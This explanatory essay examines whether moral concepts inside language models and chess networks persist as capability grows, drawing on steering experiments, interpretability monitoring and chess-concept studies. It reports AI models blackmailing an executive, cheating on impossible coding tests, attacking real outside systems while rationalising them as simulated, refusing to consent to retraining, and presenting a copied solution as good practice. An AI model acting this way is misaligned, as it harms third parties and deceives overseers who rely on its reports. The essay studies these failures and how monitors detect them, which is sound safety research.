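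Anthropic's explanation is that the feature represents both the act and its bad connotation. A little more activation brings the idea to mind, and a lot more triggers refusal. We can write the chance that the model carries out the act as

$$P(\text{act}) = P(\text{consider}) \times \left(1 - P(\text{refuse} \mid \text{consider})\right)$$

The following made-up numbers reproduce both patterns:

| Push along the feature | Model considers the act | Model refuses after considering it | Model carries out the act |
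|---|---|---|---|
| Strongly negative | 5% | 0% | 5% |
| None | 40% | 10% | 36% |
| Moderately positive | 70% | 20% | 56% |
| Strongly positive | 95% | 90% | 9.5% |

If this explanation is right, a monitor can't tell from a high reading on a wrongdoing feature whether the act has become more or less likely. Steering results are also easy to misread. An experimenter who tried only strong steering would conclude that the feature restrains the model, although at natural levels it might mainly suggest the idea of wrongdoing.

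To support the claim about the bad connotation, Anthropic reports that the ten emotion vectors most similar to the feature are all negative and intense, with "hateful", "disgusted" and "enraged" at the top. But those three have cosine similarities of only 0.13 with the feature, and Anthropic doesn't report what similarity to expect by chance. Vectors for similar emotions also point in similar directions, so the ten matches are much less than ten independent pieces of evidence. The refusals under strong steering are better evidence for the explanation.

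### Emotion vectors and misconduct

Anthropic also looked for representations that make destructive actions more or less likely. It took real coding sessions, cut them off just before the model did something destructive, and had an early version of Mythos Preview continue each one many times. Steering with vectors for positive emotions such as "peaceful" and "relaxed" increased the rate of destructive actions. Vectors for frustration and paranoia reduced it, as did those for cautious, analytical or perfectionist personalities. The vectors that reduced destructive actions also made the model deliberate more before acting, which probably explains much of their effect.

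The same pattern appeared without steering. In the steps before a destructive action, representations of positive emotions were more active, and those of negative emotions and careful personalities were less active, than at similar moments when the model stopped to think. So wrongdoing features are only one of several influences on whether the model does harm, and representations with no obvious moral content can also matter.

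Results from an earlier model partly conflict with this. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 1,200 short stories for each of 171 emotions. For each emotion, they computed a difference in means by taking the average activation on its stories and subtracting the average over all the emotions. They then removed the components that varied most in emotionally neutral text.

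In one test, the model works as an email assistant at a fictional company and finds out that an executive is having an affair. The same executive may be about to wipe the model. Pushing the model's activations towards "desperate" by 5% of their typical size led to blackmail in 72% of trials. An equal push towards "calm" reduced the rate to zero. In a second test, the model had to write code to pass a set of tests that no honest solution could pass. The rate of cheating rose from about 5% with the strongest push away from desperation to about 70% with the strongest push towards it. The transcript that Sofroniew and colleagues present from the desperate condition contained no sign of desperation, so a reader would not have noticed the cause.

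The calm vector prevented misconduct in Sonnet 4.5, while peaceful and relaxed vectors encouraged it in Mythos Preview. These results involve different models and vectors, but also different kinds of misconduct. Blackmail and cheating on an impossible test take some planning, and pressure supplies a motive for them. Destructive actions in coding sessions often come from acting too quickly, and calm may remove a reason to stop and check. The effect of a human concept on a model's behaviour thus seems to depend on the situation, even when the concept is stable. Sofroniew and colleagues found that the effect can also vary with steering strength within one test. Slight steering towards anger made blackmail more common, but stronger steering led the model to reveal the affair to the whole company, so it could no longer use the secret as leverage.

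### What was there before post-training

Sofroniew and colleagues measured the activation of the same emotion vectors in Sonnet 4.5 and its base model, just before the model's answer. Across emotions, the two models' activations correlated at 0.83 on neutral questions and 0.67 on emotionally difficult ones. Post-training generally made gloomy and reflective emotions more active and playful or spiteful ones less active. The researchers assumed that the vectors kept their meaning and didn't measure whether their directions had changed. Still, the correlations would probably have been much lower if post-training had thoroughly rearranged the emotion directions. The two models also had largely the same preferences among activities, except that the post-trained model had a weaker preference for unsafe and misaligned ones.

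Anthropic tested whether Mythos Preview's misconduct came from post-training. It collected transcripts in which a post-trained model had misbehaved, cut them off just before the bad act, and let both the base model and the final model continue them. The final model cheated on tasks and was overeager more often than the base model. Deception and destructive actions were already present in the base model and were slightly less common after post-training.

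Two biases affect this comparison. Anthropic selected transcripts in which post-trained models had misbehaved, which favours finding more misconduct after post-training than before. But the base model had to continue text in which an agent was already heading towards a bad act, and a model trained to predict text may continue that pattern. Its rate of misconduct here is therefore weak evidence of what it would do from a fresh start.

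Anthropic also found that a feature's effect on behaviour often changed during post-training. This is the most direct evidence from a frontier model about the third sense of persistence, staying in use. In the notation of the earlier example, the activations $h$ can continue to represent a concept while training changes the weights $w$ that act on it. Anthropic couldn't explain the behavioural changes by particular features becoming more or less active. In some cases, it had more success searching the training data, where it found examples of very similar behaviour being rewarded.

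### How aware is "aware"?

In June 2026, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5 extended this monitoring to every transcript during most of post-training. According to its summary, the model sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions and "is aware that these actions are transgressive" while taking them. The detailed findings limit this to "some cases". According to the methods section, descriptions from the newer verbaliser, part of a system called a natural language autoencoder, show that the model associates its situation with a concept, but don't establish that it is reasoning about the concept or acting on it. The evidence supports only this more cautious interpretation.

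Some episodes are stronger evidence than others. In one, a user swore at the model over drafting errors, and the model's written reasoning described the complaints as legitimate, but the verbaliser described the user as manipulative and abusive. No such words appeared in the conversation, so the verbaliser can't have copied them. In another, the model refused to consent to retraining but promised not to sabotage it, and the verbaliser produced phrases about "weighing sabotage". The model had just written the word "sabotage", so the verbaliser may have picked up only the topic. Anthropic warns against taking these phrases as the model's real attitude.

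A probe's label can also be misleading. A probe for boredom unexpectedly flagged an episode in which the model copied a reference solution and presented its choice as good engineering practice. Anthropic had also told the automated investigator that produced these cases to look for mismatches between internal representations and stated reasoning, so the published examples were likely to contain them.

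Misconduct of this kind was rare in ordinary use. Anthropic's monitors found Mythos 5 getting around restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of the completions they checked. Moral concepts clearly don't govern the model's actions reliably, but given such a low rate, they may still do so most of the time.

### Break-ins during security tests

More serious evidence came from four accidents in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during security exercises. Anthropic published an assessment of them in September 2026. The instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a setup mistake had left the models connected. Anthropic had at first concluded that the models attacked real targets because they believed the targets were part of the exercise, but it later decided that it had relied too heavily on what the models said they believed.

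During the incident, Mythos 5 kept describing the internet as simulated, and it clearly recognised evidence that the systems were real in only about 1% of its actions. When Anthropic showed individual tool outputs from the incident to separate copies of the model, the copies judged 79% of them to come from real systems. The copies had the same weights, so the difference must have come from the context, much as the factual directions in Gemma changed over a conversation.

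Anthropic then edited the transcripts and let the models continue from various points:

| Model | What Anthropic added | Continued without the addition | Continued with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Signs that the systems were real | About 45% | About 45% |
| Mythos 5 | Reminder of the permitted targets, three turns earlier | 100% | 60% |
| Mythos 5 | The same reminder, immediately before | 100% | 10% |
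| Opus 4.7 | Record showing that the target was a real business | 69% | 67% |
| Opus 4.7 | Notice that access was not permitted | 69% | 23% |
| Opus 4.7 | Note from the operator forbidding access | 69% | 0% |

When Mythos 5 was about to commit to its plan, the signs that the systems were real raised the share of continuations in which it said the target might be real from about 11% to 88%, but it acted just as often. Only an unambiguous statement that the target was on the public internet stopped it from following its original route, and in 22% of those trials it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing. Opus 4.7 had already recognised that its target was real but assumed it had permission, so its behaviour changed in response to information about permission, not about whether the target was real. In both models, a clear enough statement of the relevant fact or rule could still control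 the action, though the effect of a reminder on Mythos 5 faded within a few turns of its own work.

Anthropic says its interpretability analyses "weakly suggested" that the model's statements might in some cases be inconsistent with its internal state, or more confident than that state, but it regards these results as inconclusive on their own. One tool measured how closely activations resembled those that usually precede words such as "probably". The resemblance was high at 11.6% of tokens in sentences that called the environment simulated, compared with 8.2% in similar sentences. The verbaliser described the environment as real during 44 of the 234 actions in which the model called it simulated. That figure is hard to interpret without knowing how often the verbaliser produces such descriptions for any text about real websites.

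Anthropic asked the model about possible harm, and it answered that its actions were harmless and its environment simulated. The verbaliser repeatedly described 103 of 2,430 answers as rationalisation. Anthropic points out that the model was writing an argument that it was in a simulation, so a phrase like "building a justification for continuing" may just describe the text.

In 225 of 300 answers, a second model, which Anthropic used only internally, indicated that it would not go ahead if it knew for certain that its target was real. In 210 of those answers it then continued anyway, usually by arguing that the target was simulated. The verbaliser detected consistent signs of rationalisation in 10 of the 210, and none in answers where the model accepted that the target was real and stopped. If the comparison group was just the remaining 15 answers, this difference is weak evidence, because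 a rate of 10 in 210 would produce no cases among 15 about half the time.

The model's answers are more informative here than the verbaliser's output. In them, the model repeatedly described attacking a real target as wrong, but it avoided applying that judgment to its own case by misjudging whether the target was real. This resembles the small models that called a shiv "just a small weapon" after reinforcement learning. A harm direction could survive training intact and still fail to prevent harm if the model can reason its way to the false conclusion that no real person is affected.

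### Asking the model about harm

Mythos 5's answers to mid-task questions suggest that it sometimes recognised a risk and went ahead anyway. Anthropic paused the incident transcript at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Shortly after the model committed to its plan, about 88% of its answers acknowledged that they might. The share then fell and was close to zero for a long stretch. When the model admitted some chance of harm, Anthropic asked why it was continuing. It withdrew the admission in 56% of these cases and stopped or limited what it was doing in only 7%. It also admitted possible harm more often when Anthropic described the question as a private note (27% of answers, compared with 13%).

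Frozen probes showed that recognising harm is separate from refusing in small models, and the early answers show a similar separation in behaviour. But the answers depended partly on how the question was worded, and answering a question about risk doesn't show that the model was considering the risk while it worked. The interpretability results for this incident cover doubt and rationalisation, not harm. Measuring a harm direction during the attack would show whether the concept of harm was inactive, or active but with too little influence on the model's action.

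A separate incident occurred at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the institute had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access for a security exercise in July 2026, with its usual safeguards against hacking switched off. Willison (2026) quotes the institute's report that it found 19 instances of unsanctioned action on the live internet in 122 runs of two exercises. The attempts on real people and organisations failed, and the institute knows of no resulting harm.

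All the white-box evidence in these cases comes from Anthropic and concerns Claude models. Civil Service World's *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing* reports that an OpenAI model, GPT-5.6-Sol, took some of the unsanctioned actions. This shows that the behaviour isn't unique to Claude, but it isn't evidence about the internal representations of OpenAI's models.

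Newer Claude models behave better in these situations. In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time. The two newer models took such actions only after stating, correctly, that their environment was simulated, so the figures may not carry over to real systems. Anthropic also had the newer models continue from decisive points in the real transcripts. They generally backed off more often than the models involved in the incidents, but in one transcript Opus 5 backed off less often than the original model. In its system card for Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its estimate of catastrophic risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low" because the incidents had made the company less certain.

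Anthropic also searched its training for the source of the biased reasoning and found no single cause. The bias appeared in transcripts from reinforcement learning but didn't become more common as training went on. Adding more training tasks designed to teach alignment made the bias less common on a separate test. At least for this failure, the amount of reinforcement learning seems to matter less than what the training rewards.

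## Evidence from systems that exceed human skill

Anthropic could describe much of what it found inside Claude in ordinary words such as "guilt" and "secrecy". A system far better than people at its task might rely on concepts that nobody has a word for. If so, the moral directions in present models may not persist in more capable ones. Researchers can already look for such concepts in chess programs, which overtook the best human players in the 1990s.

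### Olah's curve

The best-known guess about how interpretability changes with capability is a graph that Chris Olah, an interpretability researcher, drew for a talk in about 2017. Evan Hubinger (2019) presented it in *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*. The graph plots how easily people can interpret a network against how strong the network is. Simple models such as linear regressions are easy to interpret. Mid-strength models are confusing, in Olah's view because they lack the capacity to express the concepts they need and use muddled substitutes. Stronger models have the capacity for the proper concepts, which people tend to recognise, so interpretability rises until about human ability. Beyond that, Olah expects concepts to stay crisp but become increasingly alien, so interpretability falls. Hubinger thinks this fall may only reflect the limits of a human observer, and that an observer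 with help from AI might still be able to interpret the stronger models.

The curve is based on a handful of image classifiers, which Olah lists in a comment under the forum post *Is the "Valley of Confused Abstractions" real?* A network that classifies handwritten digits is easy to understand if it has no hidden layer and very hard to understand if it has one. AlexNet, a larger classifier of photographs, has quite a few neurons with a recognisable meaning, and its successor InceptionV1 seems clearer still. Olah calls these observations unsystematic and asks people not to take the graph too seriously. None of the networks was far beyond human ability, so no data supported the falling part of the curve.

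Interpretability has not kept rising in vision models. *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (2023) collected more than 120,000 human responses to 767 units in nine networks. None of the networks was easier to interpret than GoogLeNet (also called InceptionV1), and the newest seemed harder. That could be the start of the predicted fall, but Olah mentions other possible reasons a network is hard to interpret. It may have overfitted its training data, or it may store more concepts than it has neurons (called superposition), so that each neuron responds to several unrelated things.

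Language models don't fit the curve well. Neel Nanda, another interpretability researcher, points out in the same discussion that single-layer transformers are easier to interpret than large ones, the reverse of what Olah saw in small image models. Olah suspects superposition matters most in language models. Among the models Yu and colleagues tested, the larger ones did not reliably represent morality more cleanly than the smaller ones.

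The graph also has only one axis for strength, which suggests that every system must learn human concepts before it exceeds human skill. A system trained without any human data might exceed human skill without learning those concepts first.

### Human concepts in a self-taught chess player

DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess only by playing against itself. Its neural network suggests moves and estimates who will win, and its search procedure uses the network to look ahead. Together they beat the best people and the previous generation of chess programs. In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022) examined the network alone to see whether it had learned human concepts anyway.

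They needed concepts that a computer could score. Many came from Stockfish 8, a conventional program whose formula for judging a position includes separate terms for king safety, threats and so on. The researchers wrote 116 more, such as whether a pawn is pinned to the king. At each of the network's 20 layers, and at many points during a million training steps, they fitted a linear probe on up to 100,000 positions from human games and tested it on 30,000 others. For concepts with a numerical value $c$ they measured

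$$r^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum (c - \hat{c})^2}{\sum (c - \bar{c})^2}$$

where $\hat{c}$ is the probe's prediction and $\bar{c}$ is the average. A perfect probe scores 1, and one that always predicts the average scores 0.

Many of the concepts were hard for probes to read from the network until about 32,000 training steps, then quickly became readable. In their longer 2021 preprint, McGrath and colleagues report that probes predicted Stockfish's total score with an $r^2$ above 0.75 from the tenth layer on and from 64,000 steps on. Probes on the raw board and on the untrained network did much worse, so the network had learned something relevant. They also predicted AlphaZero's estimate of the game's result from the difference in pieces alone. The resulting values for the knight, rook and other pieces settled near those taught to beginners.

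The overlap between AlphaZero's concepts and those of human players is good evidence for natural abstraction, at least in chess, because the game was all that AlphaZero shared with people. A second training run gave similar results for the concepts, but opening moves varied more between runs. After the first moves of the Ruy Lopez, a common opening, two of four runs preferred one standard reply about 90% of the time and the other two preferred a different one. The replies are about equally good, so neither has an advantage that would make the runs converge on it. Some moral conventions are probably more like these replies than like the value of a rook, so more capable systems may not converge on them.

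### What AlphaZero stopped representing

The concepts that faded are more informative about persistence. AlphaZero's agreement with Stockfish about threats rose during training, then fell as AlphaZero became stronger. After about 100,000 steps, Stockfish's score for material also became harder to read from AlphaZero's later layers. On its own, this looks like the start of the part of Olah's curve where a model's concepts become alien.

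But Stockfish's material score combines a count of pieces with adjustments for the position. McGrath and colleagues found that the plain difference in pieces became easier to probe deeper in the trained network, as did whether the opponent threatens checkmate on the next move. So AlphaZero seems to have moved away from Stockfish's way of weighing material and threats while keeping the simpler facts behind it. The researchers add that a concept may fade from late layers because the network has already used it, or because it has taken a form that a linear probe can't read.

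Probes like these find only the concepts researchers chose to look for. In *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) used a method that needs no human labels. They studied Leela Chess Zero, an open program whose network plays at grandmaster level without search, and trained sparse replacements that imitate each layer's computation with a few active features. Three chess players rated, from 1 to 5, how consistently each feature responded to one thing. Features from the MLP layers averaged 4.15, compared with 2.05 for the network's own neurons.

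The same superhuman or nearly superhuman network can therefore look clear or muddled depending on the tool, which is awkward for any graph of interpretability against strength. Lin and colleagues also wrote explicit rules for a selection of features and checked how well they held:

| What the feature seems to detect | Share of activations that fit the rule | Share of cases under the rule that activate the feature |
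|---|---|---|
| An opposing knight | 100% | 100% |
| An opposing piece that a pawn can capture | 97.0% | 86.6% |
| A possible exchange of queens | 74.6% | 49.5% |
| A square where the opposing queen threatens mate in one | 67.0% | 10.0% |

The low figures in the last column mean that the human description is broader than the feature. Lin and colleagues attribute this to splitting, in which several narrow features each cover part of what people treat as one concept. These categories are finer than ours but still recognisable. The researchers chose which features to list, so the table doesn't show how many of the rest have any human description. They also removed features from the running network and measured how the probabilities of its moves changed, which is better evidence that the network uses those features than a probe can give.

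Conventional chess programs may play less like humans than transformer networks do. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (Monroe and Chalmers, 2024) reports that its networks recognise trapped pieces and fortresses (defensive set-ups that the stronger side can't break), which the top conventional programs have trouble with.

By contrast, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* that the 270-million-parameter transformer they studied becomes less human-like as it becomes more capable. Their best probes recognised six strategic concepts with about 80% to 85% accuracy in early layers, but typically only 50% to 65% by layer 15 of 18. However, they compared layers of one network, not weaker and stronger networks. The drop may occur because late layers have to turn an assessment into a move. Probe accuracy for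 threats also peaked in an early layer of AlphaZero.

The researchers' second test fits their conclusion even less well. It used Chess960, which shuffles the pieces' starting places and which this network plays far worse than ordinary chess. If skill made the network's concepts less human, they should look more human in Chess960. Instead, when the researchers applied their sparse probes from ordinary chess, accuracy for knight outposts fell from 83.6% to 72.4%. The exact size of the drop is uncertain because they used only 40 Chess960 positions per concept. Still, the result suggests that a concept that works in familiar positions may fit unfamiliar ones less well.

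### Concepts that people had to learn from the machine

AlphaZero also has concepts that don't appear in human games. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues extracted some of these concepts and taught them to grandmasters (*Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, 2025).

The researchers first ran 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games and as many from grandmasters' games through AlphaZero's network. In two late layers, the activations from AlphaZero's games spanned more dimensions, although the board positions themselves spanned fewer. To find individual concepts, the researchers compared the line of play that AlphaZero's search preferred with lines it had rejected. They looked for a vector with as few nonzero entries as possible that scored the preferred line higher at every step. They kept a concept if examples of it helped another AI system play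 such positions better and if it carried information specific to AlphaZero's games.

In one example, White has a queen and rooks lined up against a weakened king. Most strong players would continue the attack by capturing a pawn or piece with a rook. AlphaZero instead retreats its queen to the back row and slowly regroups on the other side of the board. This gives Black time to respond, but it is the only plan that keeps White's advantage.

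Four top grandmasters, all current or former world champions, tried puzzles of this kind, studied AlphaZero's solutions to others, and then tried again, choosing AlphaZero's moves more often than before. Schut and colleagues say only that the results "suggest" an improvement, which seems right for four people. Some of the gain could also have come from practice with unusual puzzles. But the players' comments indicated that they understood the plans, so the best human players could understand at least some of AlphaZero's concepts. The process would have excluded concepts too strange to teach, and the study doesn't show how many there were.

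### Added or replaced

New concepts threaten the persistence of old ones only by replacing them. Schut and colleagues report that AlphaZero's discoveries often combine familiar chess concepts in ways that break the usual human principles, which seems closer to addition than replacement. Counting the dimensions that two sets of games span cannot show which has occurred, because the set that spans more dimensions may still lack some that the other has.

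The move a player chooses in the example above can't show whether a new concept has been added to an old one or has replaced it. Suppose, with invented scores, that the concept of attacking the king gives the rook capture 3 points and the queen's retreat 1, while a new concept of regrouping gives them 0 and 4. A player who has only the first concept captures. A player who adds the two scores together retreats, by 5 points to 3, and so does a player who has replaced the first concept with the second. Telling the last two players apart requires a position in which regrouping gives every move the same score. There, the player with both concepts still attacks the king, and the other has no preference.

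The human concept keeps its full weight in the second player, but other considerations outweigh it. That is harmless in chess, where attacking the king is only a means of winning. It matters more for a concept that people want a system to treat as a limit. If an AI kept its concept of consent intact but added ten other considerations that usually outweighed it, a probe would not detect the problem.

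### Vision and reading

Vision and language research has directly measured how human-like networks are as they improve. *Harmonizing the object recognition strategies of deep neural networks with humans* (Fel et al., 2022) compared 84 image classifiers with people and found that the more accurate networks tended to rely on different parts of the image from the ones people use. Training networks to rely on the same parts as people made them more human-like again and also more accurate. *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels* (Muttenthaler et al., 2025) fine-tuned large vision models towards human judgments of similarity, which made them more human-like and better at handling unfamiliar data. In these cases, the networks had drifted away from people because nothing in their original training discouraged it, and reversing the drift did not reduce performance.

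The classic result for language concerns reading speed. People slow down at words they don't expect, and a language model gives a measure of how unexpected a word is:

$$\text{surprisal} = -\log_2 p(\text{word} \mid \text{preceding text})$$

Among small language models, those that predicted text better had also matched human reading times better. Oh and Schuler (2023), in *Why Does Surprisal From Larger Transformer-Based Language Models Provide a Poorer Fit to Human Reading Times?*, found that among larger models, better prediction went with a worse match. Part of the reason is that large models are trained on so much text that they predict rare words, such as names, better than people do.

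Kuribayashi and colleagues (2025) revised this picture in *Large Language Models Are Human-Like Internally* by taking predictions from the middle of the network as well as from its last layer. In larger models, some of these earlier predictions matched human reading at least as well as those of small models did. This is a fairly clear case of addition, since the human-like prediction is still there and later layers improve on it, although the output alone doesn't show this.

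### Moral judgment in larger models

None of these tasks involves moral judgment, but *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models* (Takemoto, 2026) comes closer. It builds on the Moral Machine, an online experiment in which people from 233 countries and territories made 40 million choices about whom a self-driving car should spare in an unavoidable crash. Takemoto gave up to 10,000 such dilemmas to 75 versions of language models, ranging from 0.27 billion to about a trillion parameters. Some of these sizes are estimates because the developers don't publish the figures.

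The dilemmas vary nine factors, including age, species, social status and whether someone is crossing legally. For each factor, Takemoto computed how much it changes the chance of being spared. If a model spares a group 70% of the time when its members are young and 30% when they are old, the effect of age is 0.4. The nine effects form a vector $a$, and the distance from people is

$$D = \|a_{\text{model}} - a_{\text{human}}\|, \qquad D \propto S^{-0.10}$$

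where $S$ is the number of parameters. A model ten times as large is about 21% closer to the human average. To halve the distance takes a model about a thousand times as large. Size accounts for half of the variation between models ($R^2 = 0.50$), and models that reason before answering are closer still, especially the small ones.

These data show no sign that larger models drift away from human moral choices. However, the study measures only answers, and two models can give the same answers for different reasons. Nearly all the models had also been through post-training, which may have taught them some of the agreement. The human average is also an odd target, since it includes whatever preference participants have for saving people who are fit or important. A model with better moral judgment than the average participant would count as further from that average.

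### How far the comparison with chess goes

AlphaZero began with no human concepts, so its training mainly tests whether such concepts form. A language model begins with human text and may later lose some of the concepts it learned there. The 2016 version of AlphaGo, DeepMind's earlier program for the board game Go, is a closer parallel because it learned from human games before improving by playing against itself. Nobody seems to have tracked what happened to human concepts during that second stage.

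If a chess system lost the concept of king safety, self-play would probably restore it, because a player who ignores king safety loses games. Rewards for software tasks would not restore most moral concepts in this way, so the moral concepts that language models learn from human text may not last.

The chess results may also overstate the similarity to human concepts, because both McGrath and colleagues and Lin and colleagues used positions from games between people, the kind that human concepts were developed to describe. AlphaZero's own games include other kinds of positions, and Schut and colleagues found the additional dimensions in those games. Moral probes tested on familiar stories can likewise miss dimensions that appear in unfamiliar situations.

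Chess also has the advantage that the result of the game settles who was right. The queen's retreat looked wrong to strong players, but deeper analysis could show that it was the best move. If an AI's judgment about consent began to differ from people's, they would have no such result to check. They would have to use their existing concepts to decide whether the AI had understood something they had missed or had lost the concept of consent.

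## How far results from current models can be extrapolated

Chess programs that exceed human skill already exist, so researchers can examine their internals directly. Claims about the moral directions of future language models are inferred from current ones. The strength of that inference depends less on how many current models have such directions than on how researchers found them, and on whether their methods would have found them even if the models didn't represent values this way.

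### Researchers find what they can name

To fit a probe for harm, researchers must first decide which texts are harmful. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) lists this need for carefully chosen data on well-defined concepts among the main challenges of probing. Because of this need, a probe can't find a concept that nobody thought to label.

Sparse autoencoders find features without labels. A language model usually then proposes a description of each feature, based on the texts that activate it and the words it makes more likely. *Sparse Auto-Encoders and Holism about Large Language Models* (2026) lists a feature that people had labelled as verbs related to the human body. The automatic description gives a different category, words for physical actions and states that involve force or effort. Both labels are in English, and a feature for a distinction that English lacks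 would get the nearest English phrase or count as uninterpretable.

The position paper *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* (2025) defines concepts through natural-language descriptions. By that definition, sparse autoencoders can reveal concepts a researcher hadn't thought of, as long as someone can put them into words.

The natural language autoencoders that Anthropic used on Mythos 5 have a similar limit. A verbaliser describes each activation in English, and a second network has to rebuild the activation from that description. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) argues that a description can identify an activation without explaining it, much as a shelf mark lets a librarian fetch the right book without knowing what it is about.

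Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Xeno-Interpretability* that the literature is not an unbiased sample of what models represent. They compare this to Fermi's question about why we see no aliens. A network can represent an enormous number of internal distinctions, yet nearly all the ones researchers report look familiar. This may be because models mostly use familiar concepts, or because researchers have mostly looked for them.

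Pierucci and colleagues also offer a counting argument. Each yes-or-no property of a network's internal state picks out a set of states, so a network with $N$ possible states has $2^N$ such properties. For a real network, most of these have no description short enough for anyone to use. This is correct but proves little, since nearly all of the properties are arbitrary sets of states, and the argument applies equally to a pocket calculator. As Pierucci and colleagues accept, only experiments can show whether trained models use any distinctions that people lack.

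An unnamed concept could matter a great deal without disturbing the usual tests. Imagine that a model's tendency to carry out a plan is

$$s = -H + 3U$$

where $H$ is how harmful the plan is and $U$ is something nobody has a word for. If the two vary independently and by the same amount, a probe could read $H$ perfectly, and steering along $H$ would change what the model does. But $H$ would account for only $1/(1+9)$, or 10%, of the variation in $s$. A researcher might notice the other 90% and still not know whether it came from an alien concept, a familiar one left off the list, or several of each. The moral-foundation directions in OLMo-2 7B left a remainder of about this size when researchers used them to account for moral dilemmas, and much of that could simply be what the dilemmas were about.

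The selection problem is worse for questions about persistence. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) point out in *The Persona Selection Model* that the representations a model keeps from pretraining may be easier to interpret than those it later learns from scratch. If so, interpretability researchers mostly find representations that persisted.

*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) uses the term "Principle of Explanatory Optimism" for the conjecture that networks have few or no concepts that are both vital to their behaviour and beyond human understanding. It argues that interpretability research needs some version of this conjecture to be true, which explains why researchers assume it but doesn't make it more likely.

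Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, doubt that larger models will come to share all our concepts. They expect superhuman systems to widen the gap, since such systems by definition do things we don't yet know how to do. That inference seems hasty, because people can often understand a method they would never have invented, as the grandmasters did when they studied AlphaZero's plans. Hewitt and colleagues also suggest giving a model's version of a concept its own name, such as "sentiment" with a subscript M for machine, to remind researchers that it may differ from ours in ways they haven't checked. This more modest suggestion is easier to accept, and it could usefully be applied to "harm" as well.

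Pierucci and colleagues propose looking for structures that researchers can locate repeatedly and that change a model's behaviour when altered, whether or not anyone can say what they mean. If a thorough search of this kind found few important structures that people couldn't describe, that would be evidence that alien concepts play a small part. Searches that begin with human labels can't provide this evidence.

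### How much a positive result should change anyone's mind

Bayes' rule gives a way to say how much a finding $E$ should count. The odds that moral directions will persist, after the finding, are

$$\frac{P(\text{persist} \mid E)}{P(\text{not} \mid E)} = \frac{P(\text{persist})}{P(\text{not})} \times \frac{P(E \mid \text{persist})}{P(E \mid \text{not})}$$

All the probabilities in this example are invented. Suppose researchers would find a moral direction in a present model with probability 0.98 if such directions will persist in much more capable systems, and 0.90 if they won't. The second figure is high because present models learn from human text, which makes them likely to form the direction whether or not it will persist. Someone who gives persistence a probability of 0.50 should therefore raise it only to 0.52 if researchers find the direction. If a model instead passed a harder test,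 which it would pass with probability 0.8 if the directions will persist and 0.4 if they won't, the same person should move from 0.50 to 0.67.

| Starting probability | Direction found | Direction not found | Harder test passed | Harder test failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.21 | 0.05 | 0.33 | 0.08 |
| 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.17 | 0.67 | 0.25 |
| 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.44 | 0.89 | 0.57 |

Failing to find the direction would have been big news, and finding it is hardly news at all.

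Weak results from many current models provide less evidence together than the same number of independent tests would, because the models learned from much the same writing and have similar architectures. About eight independent findings of the first kind would equal one pass of the harder test. But if human text produces the direction, it will do so in the ninth model as it did in the first eight, and the ninth result will add almost nothing.

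People who read the same evidence differently often disagree more about how likely the evidence is under each view than about how likely each view was to begin with. Soares, in *A central AI alignment problem* (2022), said in advance that a language model's good answers to moral questions are "not much evidence either way", since he expected them even if alignment is very hard. For him the likelihood ratio is close to 1, and if that is right, the answers barely support his own view either. He admits that people who doubt his view may go on doubting it until it is too late, because he expects little further warning. He fairly states in advance what could change his mind: a better technical understanding of intelligence, or systems that pass certain capability thresholds without the break in alignment he predicts.

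A test can yield a likelihood ratio far from 1 only if the two sides predict different results. For example, someone who suspects that long reinforcement learning weakens the link between a model's moral concepts and its decisions would still expect the next lightly trained chat model to have a moral direction. An opponent would expect the same, so finding one doesn't favor either view. They disagree about what happens when the same model gets a hundred times as much reinforcement learning, so an experiment that varies only the amount of reinforcement learning can distinguish their views. Comparing two companies' models is a poor substitute because the models also differ in size, data and order of training, any of which could explain the result.

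Even a good trend describes only the measured range. If a model declined 95% of harmful opportunities after 100 steps of training, 94% after 1,000 and 93% after 10,000, extending the trend would give 90% after 10 million. But the trend would not predict a rare strategy that the model first finds at step 100,000.

Marks and colleagues offer an observation that covers a wider range of post-training than most experiments do. Developers greatly increased post-training during 2025, and the three researchers did not have the impression that human-like character became a worse guide to how AI assistants behave. This is the right kind of comparison because post-training, the suspected cause, did vary. However, the observation is an impression, and much else about the models changed in the same year.

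### Would superintelligence be a break with the past?

Extrapolation is safest when the conditions that produced a result stay roughly the same, but Soares thinks they won't. In his view, capable systems tend to develop the same skills because many kinds of training teach the same lessons about how to reason and plan, and mistakes in either have bad consequences. He sees no similar pressure on systems to adopt the goals their developers intended. He expects that at some point a system will start working well far outside its training conditions, a change he calls the "sharp left turn", and will stop behaving well.

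His main analogy is human evolution. Natural selection favoured whatever helped our ancestors leave descendants, and it produced creatures who enjoyed food and sex. For a very long time, pursuing those pleasures usually helped people leave descendants too. When people came to understand reproduction, they invented condoms rather than adopting the goal of having as many descendants as possible.

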